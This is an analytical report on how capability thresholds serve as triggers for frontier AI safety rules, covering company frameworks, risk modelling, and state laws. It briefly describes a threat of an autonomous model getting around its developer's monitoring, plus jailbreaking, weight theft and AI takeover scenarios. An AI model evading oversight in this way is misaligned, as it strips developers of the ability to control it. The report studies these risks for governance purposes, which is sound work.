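# What a capability threshold needs in order to work as a trigger for AI governance

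## What a capability trigger is and what it takes for granted

A capability trigger is a rule that bases the protections required for an AI model on what the model can do. Someone specifies a dangerous ability in advance, and the developer tests new models for it. If a model has the ability or comes near it, the developer may not proceed with that model without stronger protections. AI companies began publishing such rules in 2023, and a few governments now require the largest developers to publish theirs.

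The rules concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. In pretraining, the developer uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to train the model for weeks or months on vast amounts of text, images and audio. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good output. The developer next combines the model with other software, such as search tools and filters, and deploys it internally to its own staff or externally to customers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them and sell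 access.

A model can therefore become dangerous before customers use it, because staff may already be using it and a thief may copy its weights. Its ability also changes after pretraining. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. So a test result applies to a model with particular tools and settings.

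In this report, an evaluation is a test meant to show what a model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering misuse, monitoring users or guarding the weights.

### From hazard to response

A capability trigger has five parts, each building on the one before. The first is a hazard, the harm that someone fears. The second is a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given actor could use an AI model to cause that harm. The third is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, written down in advance, at which the policy calls for action. The fourth is an evaluation with a cutoff score. A score past the cutoff serves as a warning that sets off the fifth part, a response.

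OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all five. In biology, one hazard is a rise in attacks by non-state groups using known agents. A model reaches the threshold, which OpenAI labels High, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" beyond the tools available in 2021. OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies for that ability and sets a score on each that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence and may ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials by outsiders. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. A High model needs tight security for its weights, and safeguards against misuse before external release. At a higher level, Critical, OpenAI is to halt development until it has specified sufficient safeguards.

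The threshold here is a statement about people and weapons, and the cutoff is a test score. Only an argument links the two, so if that argument is bad, the trigger can fail even if everyone follows the procedure.

### One commitment from end to end

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these policies in 2023, worked through a single example of an if-then commitment in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place, or work must be delayed until they are.

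The hazard in Karnofsky's example is an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and few of them would want to. A model that could advise anyone would remove the protection this scarcity provides. His threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively and so give the actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes describe the actor as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant experience. He suggests that "substantial" should mean more than 10 percent.

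If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only if a determined actor would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both conditions are necessary because users can often talk a model out of its refusals (jailbreaking), and anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training altogether. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store such a model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

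Ideally, an experimenter would test for the capability by recruiting determined amateurs, giving them all basic equipment, textbooks and search engines, giving half of them the model as well, and counting how many in each group built and released the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes. Participants could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless material. A human expert could play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which would reveal the steps at which advice helps most. The easiest tests to run are sets of questions about chemistry and biology, which were the most common kind when he wrote. These can help rule out the dangerous ability, since a model that fails the easier test presumably lacks the harder ability, but a pass doesn't establish that the model has it.

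Testers also have to make a serious effort at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Because the tests are easier than the real task, the developer can act when results suggest the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it. The gap between that warning point and the threshold is a safety buffer.

Karnofsky proposes a separate test for the response. A red team, a group that deliberately attacks the system, tries to extract the dangerous help and certifies the safeguards only if it can't. For securing the model's weights, he points to guidelines from the research institute RAND. He expects that in the long run, making sure companies take these steps will require outside auditors and regulation.

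Karnofsky's example is unusually concrete, but it is less precise than it looks. He offers the budget and the 10 percent as illustrations and leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. No practical test can directly measure a one-in-ten chance of success. His threshold also doesn't match his ideal experiment. The threshold concerns the actor's total chance of success with the model, while the experiment also measures uplift, the difference the model makes. If amateurs could already succeed one time in ten, a model that added nothing might meet the threshold as worded.

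### Where such triggers exist

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies, of which nine contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic substantially changed its own in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newer frameworks were fuller but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

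Some of these documents have since gained legal force. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York passed the RAISE Act that December, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*; an amendment in March 2026 brought New York close to California's approach. An Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and METR (2026) puts California's fine at up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, companies that sign a code of practice under the AI Act commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

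California's law requires developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents this as a deliberate arrangement in which companies design the practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies check that evidence. However, a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to word it loosely.

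### Why the rule depends on capability

A policy could use a trigger other than capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the main options. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, is easy to measure and determines which models some laws cover. But it is a poor measure of danger. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given number of deaths, is closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators base such limits on long records of failures, which AI lacks. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and it is easier to measure than risk.

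Karnofsky's argument for the conditional form is as much political as technical. People who disagree sharply about whether dangerous abilities will arrive soon, late or never can still agree on what should happen if one arrives. Those who expect one soon get safeguards soon, and those who think none will arrive give up little beyond the cost of testing. Developers get a target for their evaluations and a date to plan towards, and harmless models are not held up.

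A little arithmetic shows how far the argument reaches. Let *p* be the chance that a model has the ability, *B* the harm that the safeguards would then avert, *C* the cost of the safeguards, including delay, and *t* the cost of testing. With a perfect test the commitment is worth having when

*p*(*B* − *C*) > *t*.

If *B* is well above *C* and testing is cheap, someone who puts *p* at 50 percent and someone who puts it at 5 percent can both sign. But suppose the test also raises a false alarm on a harmless model with probability *f*. The condition becomes

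*p*(*B* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*fC* > *t*.

Suppose *B* is ten times *C* and testing costs nothing. Someone who puts the probability at 5 percent can then tolerate false alarms on up to about 47 percent of harmless models, while someone who puts it at 1 percent can tolerate only about 9 percent. These figures are invented and assume a test that never misses a dangerous model, but they illustrate why the compromise settles disagreement about timing only if both sides trust the test and believe that the harm would outweigh the cost of preventing it. Otherwise, the disagreement returns as a dispute over whether the "if" has come true.

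Karnofsky concedes much of this. He writes that nobody will ever fully rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, so people who think the risks are huge and imminent may find the framework too lax. He adds that others doubt anyone can usefully weigh benefits and drawbacks ahead of time. He also thinks the framework is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

### The four conditions

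A trigger of this kind works only if the hazard can be defined in advance, measured reliably, detected before the threshold is crossed, and tied to a feasible response.

A hazard is definable in advance if someone can specify, before the model exists, who the user is, what the model helps that user achieve, and how much more this is than the user could achieve without it. The definition fails if two informed people who know everything the model can do still disagree about whether it is over the threshold, and more testing cannot fix this. The definition also fails if the harm happens in a way that it leaves out.

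Reliable measurement requires a test that the developer can run within its budget and the time available, with a cutoff that rarely puts dangerous models below it or harmless ones above it. This condition fails when no possible score would settle whether a model is dangerous. A company's verdict that it "cannot rule out" an ability is a sign of this problem. OpenAI used those words about critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026). A cautious policy can use such a verdict as a trigger, but the trigger then depends on the limits of the test as well as the ability of the model.

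Detection before the crossing requires lead time to be at least as long as response time. Lead time runs from the alarm until the dangerous ability exists or is in use, and response time runs from the alarm until the safeguards work. When lead time ends depends on the threat model. It ends at release if the danger comes from customers, but as soon as the ability appears if the danger comes from theft of the weights or from the model's use inside the company.

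The response is feasible if some measure would reduce the risk to the level the policy accepts, the developer is able to put it in place, and the people with authority do so when it is needed. A developer can always technically stop work, so if the fallback is a halt, feasibility depends on whether the company will accept the losses while its competitors continue.

### Two published lists of criteria

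Two lists of criteria for choosing capabilities can be compared with these conditions. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives five desiderata. In it, Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

- The tripwire connects to a plausible threat model.
- Keeping the risk low could take challenging mitigations. Where a cheap fix exists, a developer can apply it at once and needs no commitment.
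- Without those mitigations the potential damage is very high. He looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion.
- The description can guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within a year or so. Once a model does well on these, no practical way remains to show that it is safe, and he would assume a strong possibility that it has the ability.
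- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

OpenAI's framework sets five criteria for a Tracked Category, a capability area for which the company sets thresholds and prepares safeguards. The risk must be plausible, with an identifiable causal path to severe harm. It must be measurable with evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm. It must be severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people could die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that the harm is immediate or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

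| Condition | Karnofsky's desiderata | OpenAI's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Definable in advance | Plausible threat model | Plausible; net new |
| Reliably measurable | Guides the design of limit evals | Measurable |
| Detectable before the crossing | None | None |
| Tied to a feasible response | In part: challenging mitigations could be needed | None |
| No counterpart among the four | Very high damage; might emerge soon | Severe; instantaneous or irremediable |

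Neither list includes detection before a model crosses the threshold. Karnofsky's item about abilities that might emerge soon comes closest, but it serves to help decide what to work on first, and an ability can be close without any warning signs. OpenAI's list also omits a feasible response. Karnofsky's covers this only partly, because he asks that the mitigations be hard but not that anyone know how to build them.

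The omissions are understandable, because both lists were made for choosing which dangers deserve a trigger, and a danger may deserve one that nobody can yet build. They still matter, because the criteria favour the hardest cases, where a late warning is almost useless. Karnofsky selects for dangers whose safeguards take a long time to prepare, and OpenAI for harms that nobody can repair. Each deals with part of the problem outside the list. Karnofsky recommends the safety buffer, and OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

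## Turning a feared harm into a capability that can be written down

To write a capability threshold, a developer must turn something people fear, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, into a statement about what a model can do. This takes six steps. The developer chooses a harm and how severe it must be, picks the actor who would cause it, traces the actor's path to the harm, finds the obstacle on that path that now stops the actor, states the model ability that would remove it, and chooses what to compare the model with. Each step involves a judgement that testing the model can't settle.

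### OpenAI's cyber thresholds, step by step

OpenAI doesn't publish its reasoning in this form, but its Preparedness Framework lists the harm it associates with each threshold. We can reconstruct most of the steps for cybersecurity from that list.

The first judgement is about severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its bar for economic damage is at least a hundred times lower, yet its top two cyber tiers have almost the same wording as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Probably nobody derived the ability from the severity figure, though it is possible that a model that could cause the smaller harm could also cause the larger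 one.

It is also hard to define who would cause the harm. The High threshold in the Preparedness Framework does not specify an attacker, while the corresponding tier in the legal framework refers to "small organizations". The type of attacker matters because a model that greatly expands what a small gang can do may add nothing for an intelligence agency. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI worries about actors who could cause a catastrophe alone. It also describes a danger with no human attacker, in which a model that can work autonomously for long periods gets around the company's own monitoring.

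For High, the harm would come from many more attacks of familiar kinds, and the obstacle is the skilled labour that each attack now requires. For Critical, the harm would come from attacks of a kind defenders have never seen. These often depend on zero-day exploits, which break into software through a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about. Such exploits are scarce, and so are people who can plan new kinds of operation around them. In both cases the developer has to judge whether that scarcity is what holds attackers back. If criminals already break into more companies than they can extort, for example, automating the break-in will add less harm than the threshold implies.

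A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches the Critical threshold if, with tools and without human intervention, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

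Suppose everyone agrees that a model broke into four of twelve well-defended systems, and that an engineer had to restart it twice. The threshold's wording doesn't settle whether four is "many" or whether a restart counts as human intervention, so people with the same evidence could classify the model differently. When OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at this level in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. That is a looser condition than no human intervention at all, though it may only be a simplification for general readers.

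The last choice is what baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021. Its High cyber threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks and gives no date. Read literally, this might exclude a stronger model if an earlier one had already removed those bottlenecks. The Critical threshold has no baseline, so it won't go out of date in the same way, but it would also apply to a model that adds nothing to tools anyone can download.

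Other companies have made different choices. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. The table breaks down six of these thresholds.

| Company | Attacker | What the model does | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled person | Enables discovery of new, high-value vulnerabilities and automates their exploitation | Publicly available research and tools |
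| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Not stated | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Not stated |
| Magic | Malicious expert | Cuts the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | The expert's cost without the model |
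| Meta | Not stated | Breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish | Black-market prices, or the time taken |
| Microsoft (High) | Low- to medium-skilled person | Gives meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Not stated |

Magic's version is the closest to being measurable, though someone would still have to estimate what a zero-day costs an expert today. Google DeepMind's version is nearly a restatement of the feared harm. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many thresholds of this kind rest only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are weakly connected to evidence about real attacks.

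### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

These thresholds all describe what a model might make possible, but almost none address how likely the harm is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose starting with likelihood. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

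The procedure has three stages. First, a company or regulator sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI system's capabilities to the harm. Finally, they use the risk model to set the capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold without safeguards. The developer then tests for that level in the usual way.

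This method helps a company set consistent thresholds. If it sets its biology and cyber thresholds in separate discussions, it may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing, whereas expected deaths or dollars can be compared across both. A company that has named its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide later that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. The method doesn't always lead to stricter rules, because there may be few willing attackers, or they may lack access to the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold set without regard to likelihood can be too restrictive.

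It is hard to decide how much risk to accept. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator looking for a limit to borrow could therefore find figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

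The time period and kinds of attack that a limit covers also matter. A limit on harm within twelve months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop, even though it would fit a company's yearly planning. A limit for one kind of attack should be stricter than a limit for all attacks combined, because it covers only part of the total.

Estimating the risk is hard because there are few past incidents to learn from, and because developers know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to different assessors, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate. They still conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, at least until the estimates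 improve.

### How far one uncertain number moves the line

An invented example shows why they are cautious. Suppose criminal groups try to shut down a regional power grid *N* times a year. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*₀ without the AI model and *q*₁ with it, and a success causes damage *D*. If every group uses the model, the extra expected damage per year is

*N*(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*D*.

If society will accept at most *L* in extra damage per year, the model reaches the threshold when

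*q*₁ = *q*₀ + *L*/(*ND*).

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and each success does $10 billion in damage. If the limit on the expected damage a model may add is $1 billion a year, the threshold is a 2 percent chance of success. But nobody knows how many attempts there really are. If there are 100, the threshold falls to 1.1 percent, and if there is only one, it rises to 11 percent. A model that gives attackers a 5 percent chance is well over the threshold in the first two cases and well under it in the third. Testing the model can't show which case is real. An error in the damage estimate by the same factor has the same effect.

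If historical records show that attackers succeed about once every ten years, the expected damage without the model is $1 billion a year, and the limit allows the success rate to double. These figures are the same whether the one success came from ten attempts or a thousand. So when a harm already happens at a known rate, a threshold set as a multiple of the current success rate is more stable than one set as an absolute chance of success. This doesn't work for an attack that has never succeeded, because there is no rate to multiply.

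The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the model makes attacks so cheap that attempts double, the whole $1 billion is used up even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. OpenAI's High cyber threshold concerns this kind of harm, and a test of whether the model helps one attacker succeed could miss it.

And even a precise value for *q*₁ is a fact about attackers in the world, which someone still has to connect to test results.

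### Attempts to supply the numbers

Since late 2025, several groups have tried to replace invented figures with estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, follows much the same structure as the example above. Analysts start with attackers who have little or no AI, and estimate how many times a year each actor attacks, which tactics an attack requires, how likely each tactic is to work, and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then estimate how these figures would change if the attackers used a model with a given benchmark score. Because the experts are unsure and disagree, the analysts represent each estimate as a range, draw values from the ranges many times, and calculate the resulting harm each time. This technique, Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible risks instead of a single figure.

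A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its benchmarks are Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks for AI models. Some of the estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert opinion, and others from language models playing the part of experts. The results suggested that AI makes attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets, though the effects vary by type of attack.

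This work directly addresses how test scores relate to attackers' success, which the companies' frameworks mostly don't. But the relationship it estimates is still based on opinion about what a score means, even after thousands of simulated draws. The estimate also depends on the benchmark. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, a better model can't score noticeably higher, so the estimated risk stops rising even if the real risk keeps rising.

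Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, favour Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as an attacker's skill or the quality of a phishing email, with arrows showing which variables influence which. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result or a reported attack, analysts can recalculate the probabilities in the rest of the network.

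The arrows are there because the steps of an attack are rarely independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers could manage each one. If the steps were independent, about 3 percent of attackers would get through all five. But if the same half can manage every step, 50 percent will. Ignoring this would make the estimate sixteen times too low, a larger error than the tenfold uncertainty above. The Berkeley researchers break phishing down into measurable variables as a case study, but they don't propose a definitive threshold.

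*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examines how far these methods can be trusted. Three of the Berkeley researchers wrote it with colleagues from SaferAI and elsewhere after a workshop with 22 experts. The paper traces quantitative risk assessment back to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a catastrophic accident into smaller failures and gave each a probability. This works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI system, because it operates in open-ended settings. Bayesian networks also become hard to compute as they grow, and they need many probabilities that experts struggle to estimate well.

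The workshop paper sorts the unsolved problems into five groups: how to structure a risk model, how much it should cover, how to combine evidence and expert judgement, how to check and update the model, and who should be responsible for it. Checking the model may be the hardest, because forecasts of rare catastrophes, unlike weather forecasts, can't be compared with a long record of outcomes. The European code of practice already requires "state of the art" risk modelling, even though Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what that is.

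### What the companies leave undefined

In the meantime, companies rely on the thresholds they have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that in other fields a risk manager first decides how much risk is acceptable and why, whereas AI developers mostly use a capability threshold in place of that decision.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the first scoring in each area, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

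Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent, and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent.

The best score on risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk a company will accept, was Meta's 22 percent. OpenAI got 16 percent, xAI got 13 percent, and nearly all the rest were below 10. Most companies describe outcomes they want to prevent, and xAI quantifies the harm from misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But no company combines a severity with a probability, so none says how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. No company explains how it arrived at its tolerance, either.

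The thresholds themselves are little better. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for quantitative thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues found that most use terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical for AI self-improvement is a partial exception. It requires a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That speed can be measured once people agree on what a generation is.

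The percentages deserve less weight than the findings behind them. The raters work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company they ranked third, and one of them is the lead author of the proposal their criteria come from. They looked only at the frameworks, so a company with good practices and a vague document would score badly. They also measured whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, and their Anthropic score is for a policy the company has since replaced. But anyone can check that none of the twelve documents gives a probability, and without one an outsider cannot tell whether a threshold is too high or too low.

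### How definitions age

A definition that is adequate when written can become inadequate as the world changes, and baselines are the clearest case. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools of 2021 and research acceleration against what its staff could do in 2024. Fixing a date matters because small gains can accumulate across models. Suppose a policy requires safeguards when a model adds three percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and five successive models each add one. No model reaches the threshold if each is compared with its predecessor, although attackers end up five points better off. With a fixed starting point, the third model reaches it.

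A baseline fixed at the tools of 2021 becomes less realistic over time, since attackers in 2026 can also use newer ones. A new model that is worse than free alternatives could still show a large uplift over that baseline, and its developer would have to restrict it without making anyone safer. Testing also gets harder, because a control group would have to work without the AI features now built into ordinary software.

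A company could instead compare its model with what competitors already offer. However, Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes systems competitors are expected to release, each company can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. They add that for many risks it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own. A baseline fixed at a set date seems better for deciding whether safeguards are needed. What attackers can already get elsewhere is relevant instead to estimating how much good the safeguards will do.

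Threat models go out of date too. In early 2025, according to Anthropic investigations that Jackson and colleagues describe, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using AI to do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A threshold built around advice to amateurs would fit the first case much better than the second.

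Sometimes the company changes the definition itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, used to have two thresholds for AI research that its models had not yet reached. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the improvement of AI systems. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both with a single threshold, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic had already interpreted the higher threshold this way. So in effect it kept the higher threshold and removed the lower one. It also dropped its commitment to produce, at the lower threshold, an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable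 level.

The new definition has some merit, because the pace of progress is closer to what people fear than whether a model can do a junior employee's job, and a job description changes as the work does. But one can test a model on a junior researcher's tasks, whereas a doubling of the pace may be visible only after it has happened. OpenAI calls its own version of this measure, a generational improvement in a fifth of the time, a "lagging indicator", and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. Anthropic's threshold is also much lower than OpenAI's, at double the pace rather than five times.

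OpenAI's definitions are changing as well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra might be the first model to reach the Critical cyber level, it also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which defines that level.

The usual reply is that setting a rough threshold and improving it later is better than having none while waiting for a good one. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already decide implicitly how much risk to accept each time they release a model, and that the difficulty of the question is a reason to start on it sooner. Williams and Freund don't expect any current framework to stay adequate, and they credit Anthropic for being willing to revise its policy, though they have concerns about this revision. The Berkeley researchers recommend using several kinds of evidence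 together because no method is perfect.

This is a convincing argument against waiting. Even a vague threshold gives a company a reason to build tests and gives outsiders something to hold it to. However, the argument assumes that revisions make thresholds better, and a company has the most reason to revise a threshold when a model is about to cross it. For example, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific cyber thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them, and that the final version of the framework, published that August, left them out. There may have been good reasons, but without a published explanation, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was fixing a flaw or weakening its commitment. Whenever a developer changes a threshold, it could make the difference clear by reporting how its current models measure against both the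 old wording and the new.

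## Dangers that a capability written in advance will miss

Even a precisely worded threshold covers only the ability it describes. Some dangers come from an ability that nobody thought to list. Others build up from many small effects, arise from what a model tends to do, or depend on how widely people use it and which other systems it interacts with. A developer that discovers a missing ability can add it to its policy, but it can't cover the other dangers this way because they aren't levels of ability in a single model.

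### Abilities that nobody foresaw

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to predict text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) recounts how OpenAI's researchers then noticed that the model could also write simple computer programs, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. Someone listing GPT-3's dangers from its intended use would have had little reason to include hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that a model might have reached OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking. GPT-3's early programs were harmless, and companies had years to add cyberattacks to their lists of dangers. They would not have that time if a new ability were dangerous as soon as it appeared.

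Stelling and colleagues rated twelve frameworks and found that most companies score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The frameworks concentrate on familiar categories, such as weapons and hacking, and describe no process for detecting other threats. OpenAI promises to review its Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information. This gives its staff a procedure to follow once someone has noticed a new danger, but little guidance on how to notice one.

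One remedy is open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a new model without a fixed list of dangers. It is fairly cheap, and it could have revealed GPT-3's ability to program. But testers can still overlook an ability, and they can't start until the model exists.

### Whether a general threshold would catch them

A more ambitious remedy is to set the threshold on something general, so that nobody has to guess which ability will be dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests for specific dangerous abilities can't be the main trigger, because it may be impossible to predict how an advanced AI system might fail. The paper, one of whose authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, instead proposes halting any training run above a set amount of compute. The same reasoning would support a threshold on another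 general measure, such as how well a model predicts text.

A general threshold can catch an unforeseen ability only if that ability comes with general progress. This is often plausible, since a model that is better at most things is probably better at some that nobody has tested. But new tools or specialised training can give an existing model a dangerous ability while barely changing its score on the general measure.

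It is also unclear where to put the line and what crossing it should cost. Once the frontier has passed a general threshold, every new frontier model sets off the alarm, whether or not it is dangerous. In the arithmetic from the first section, this makes the false-alarm rate *f* equal to 1. With free testing, the commitment is then worth having only when

*pB* > *C*.

If the safeguards would avert ten times the harm they cause, a halt makes sense only to someone who puts the chance of a hidden catastrophic ability above 10 percent. People disagree about that probability. A conditional promise was attractive because they could sign it without agreeing on the probability, and a general threshold gives up much of that advantage.

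Agreement is easier when the response is less burdensome. If a developer responds to the alarm with a month of open-ended testing and a limited release, and this is a tenth as burdensome as a halt and averts half as much harm, it is worthwhile for anyone who puts the probability above 2 percent. So a general threshold looks more useful for deciding when to search harder than for deciding when to stop.

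A search can miss the danger that justifies the halt, as Al Ramiah and colleagues might reply, but their proposal also depends on tests. They concede that a fixed compute limit goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. An expert panel would therefore lower the limit when a model reached a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than the previous best. They think such tests would work for this because the panel would be tracking general progress and wouldn't need to recognise a particular danger. They would still want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

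### Harm that builds up without a starting point

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic shocks, that reinforce one another and weaken society until a crisis it could once have survived causes a collapse. Capability thresholds suit decisive risks better, because one can at least try to describe the ability that such an event would require.

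*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. For example, a state that lives on taxes from its workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, but less of one if most of its revenue comes from AI companies. Changes in one area also make it harder to resist changes in another, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their money influencing governments. None of this requires a malicious model or a sudden jump in ability, and each step may look like an improvement to the people who take it.

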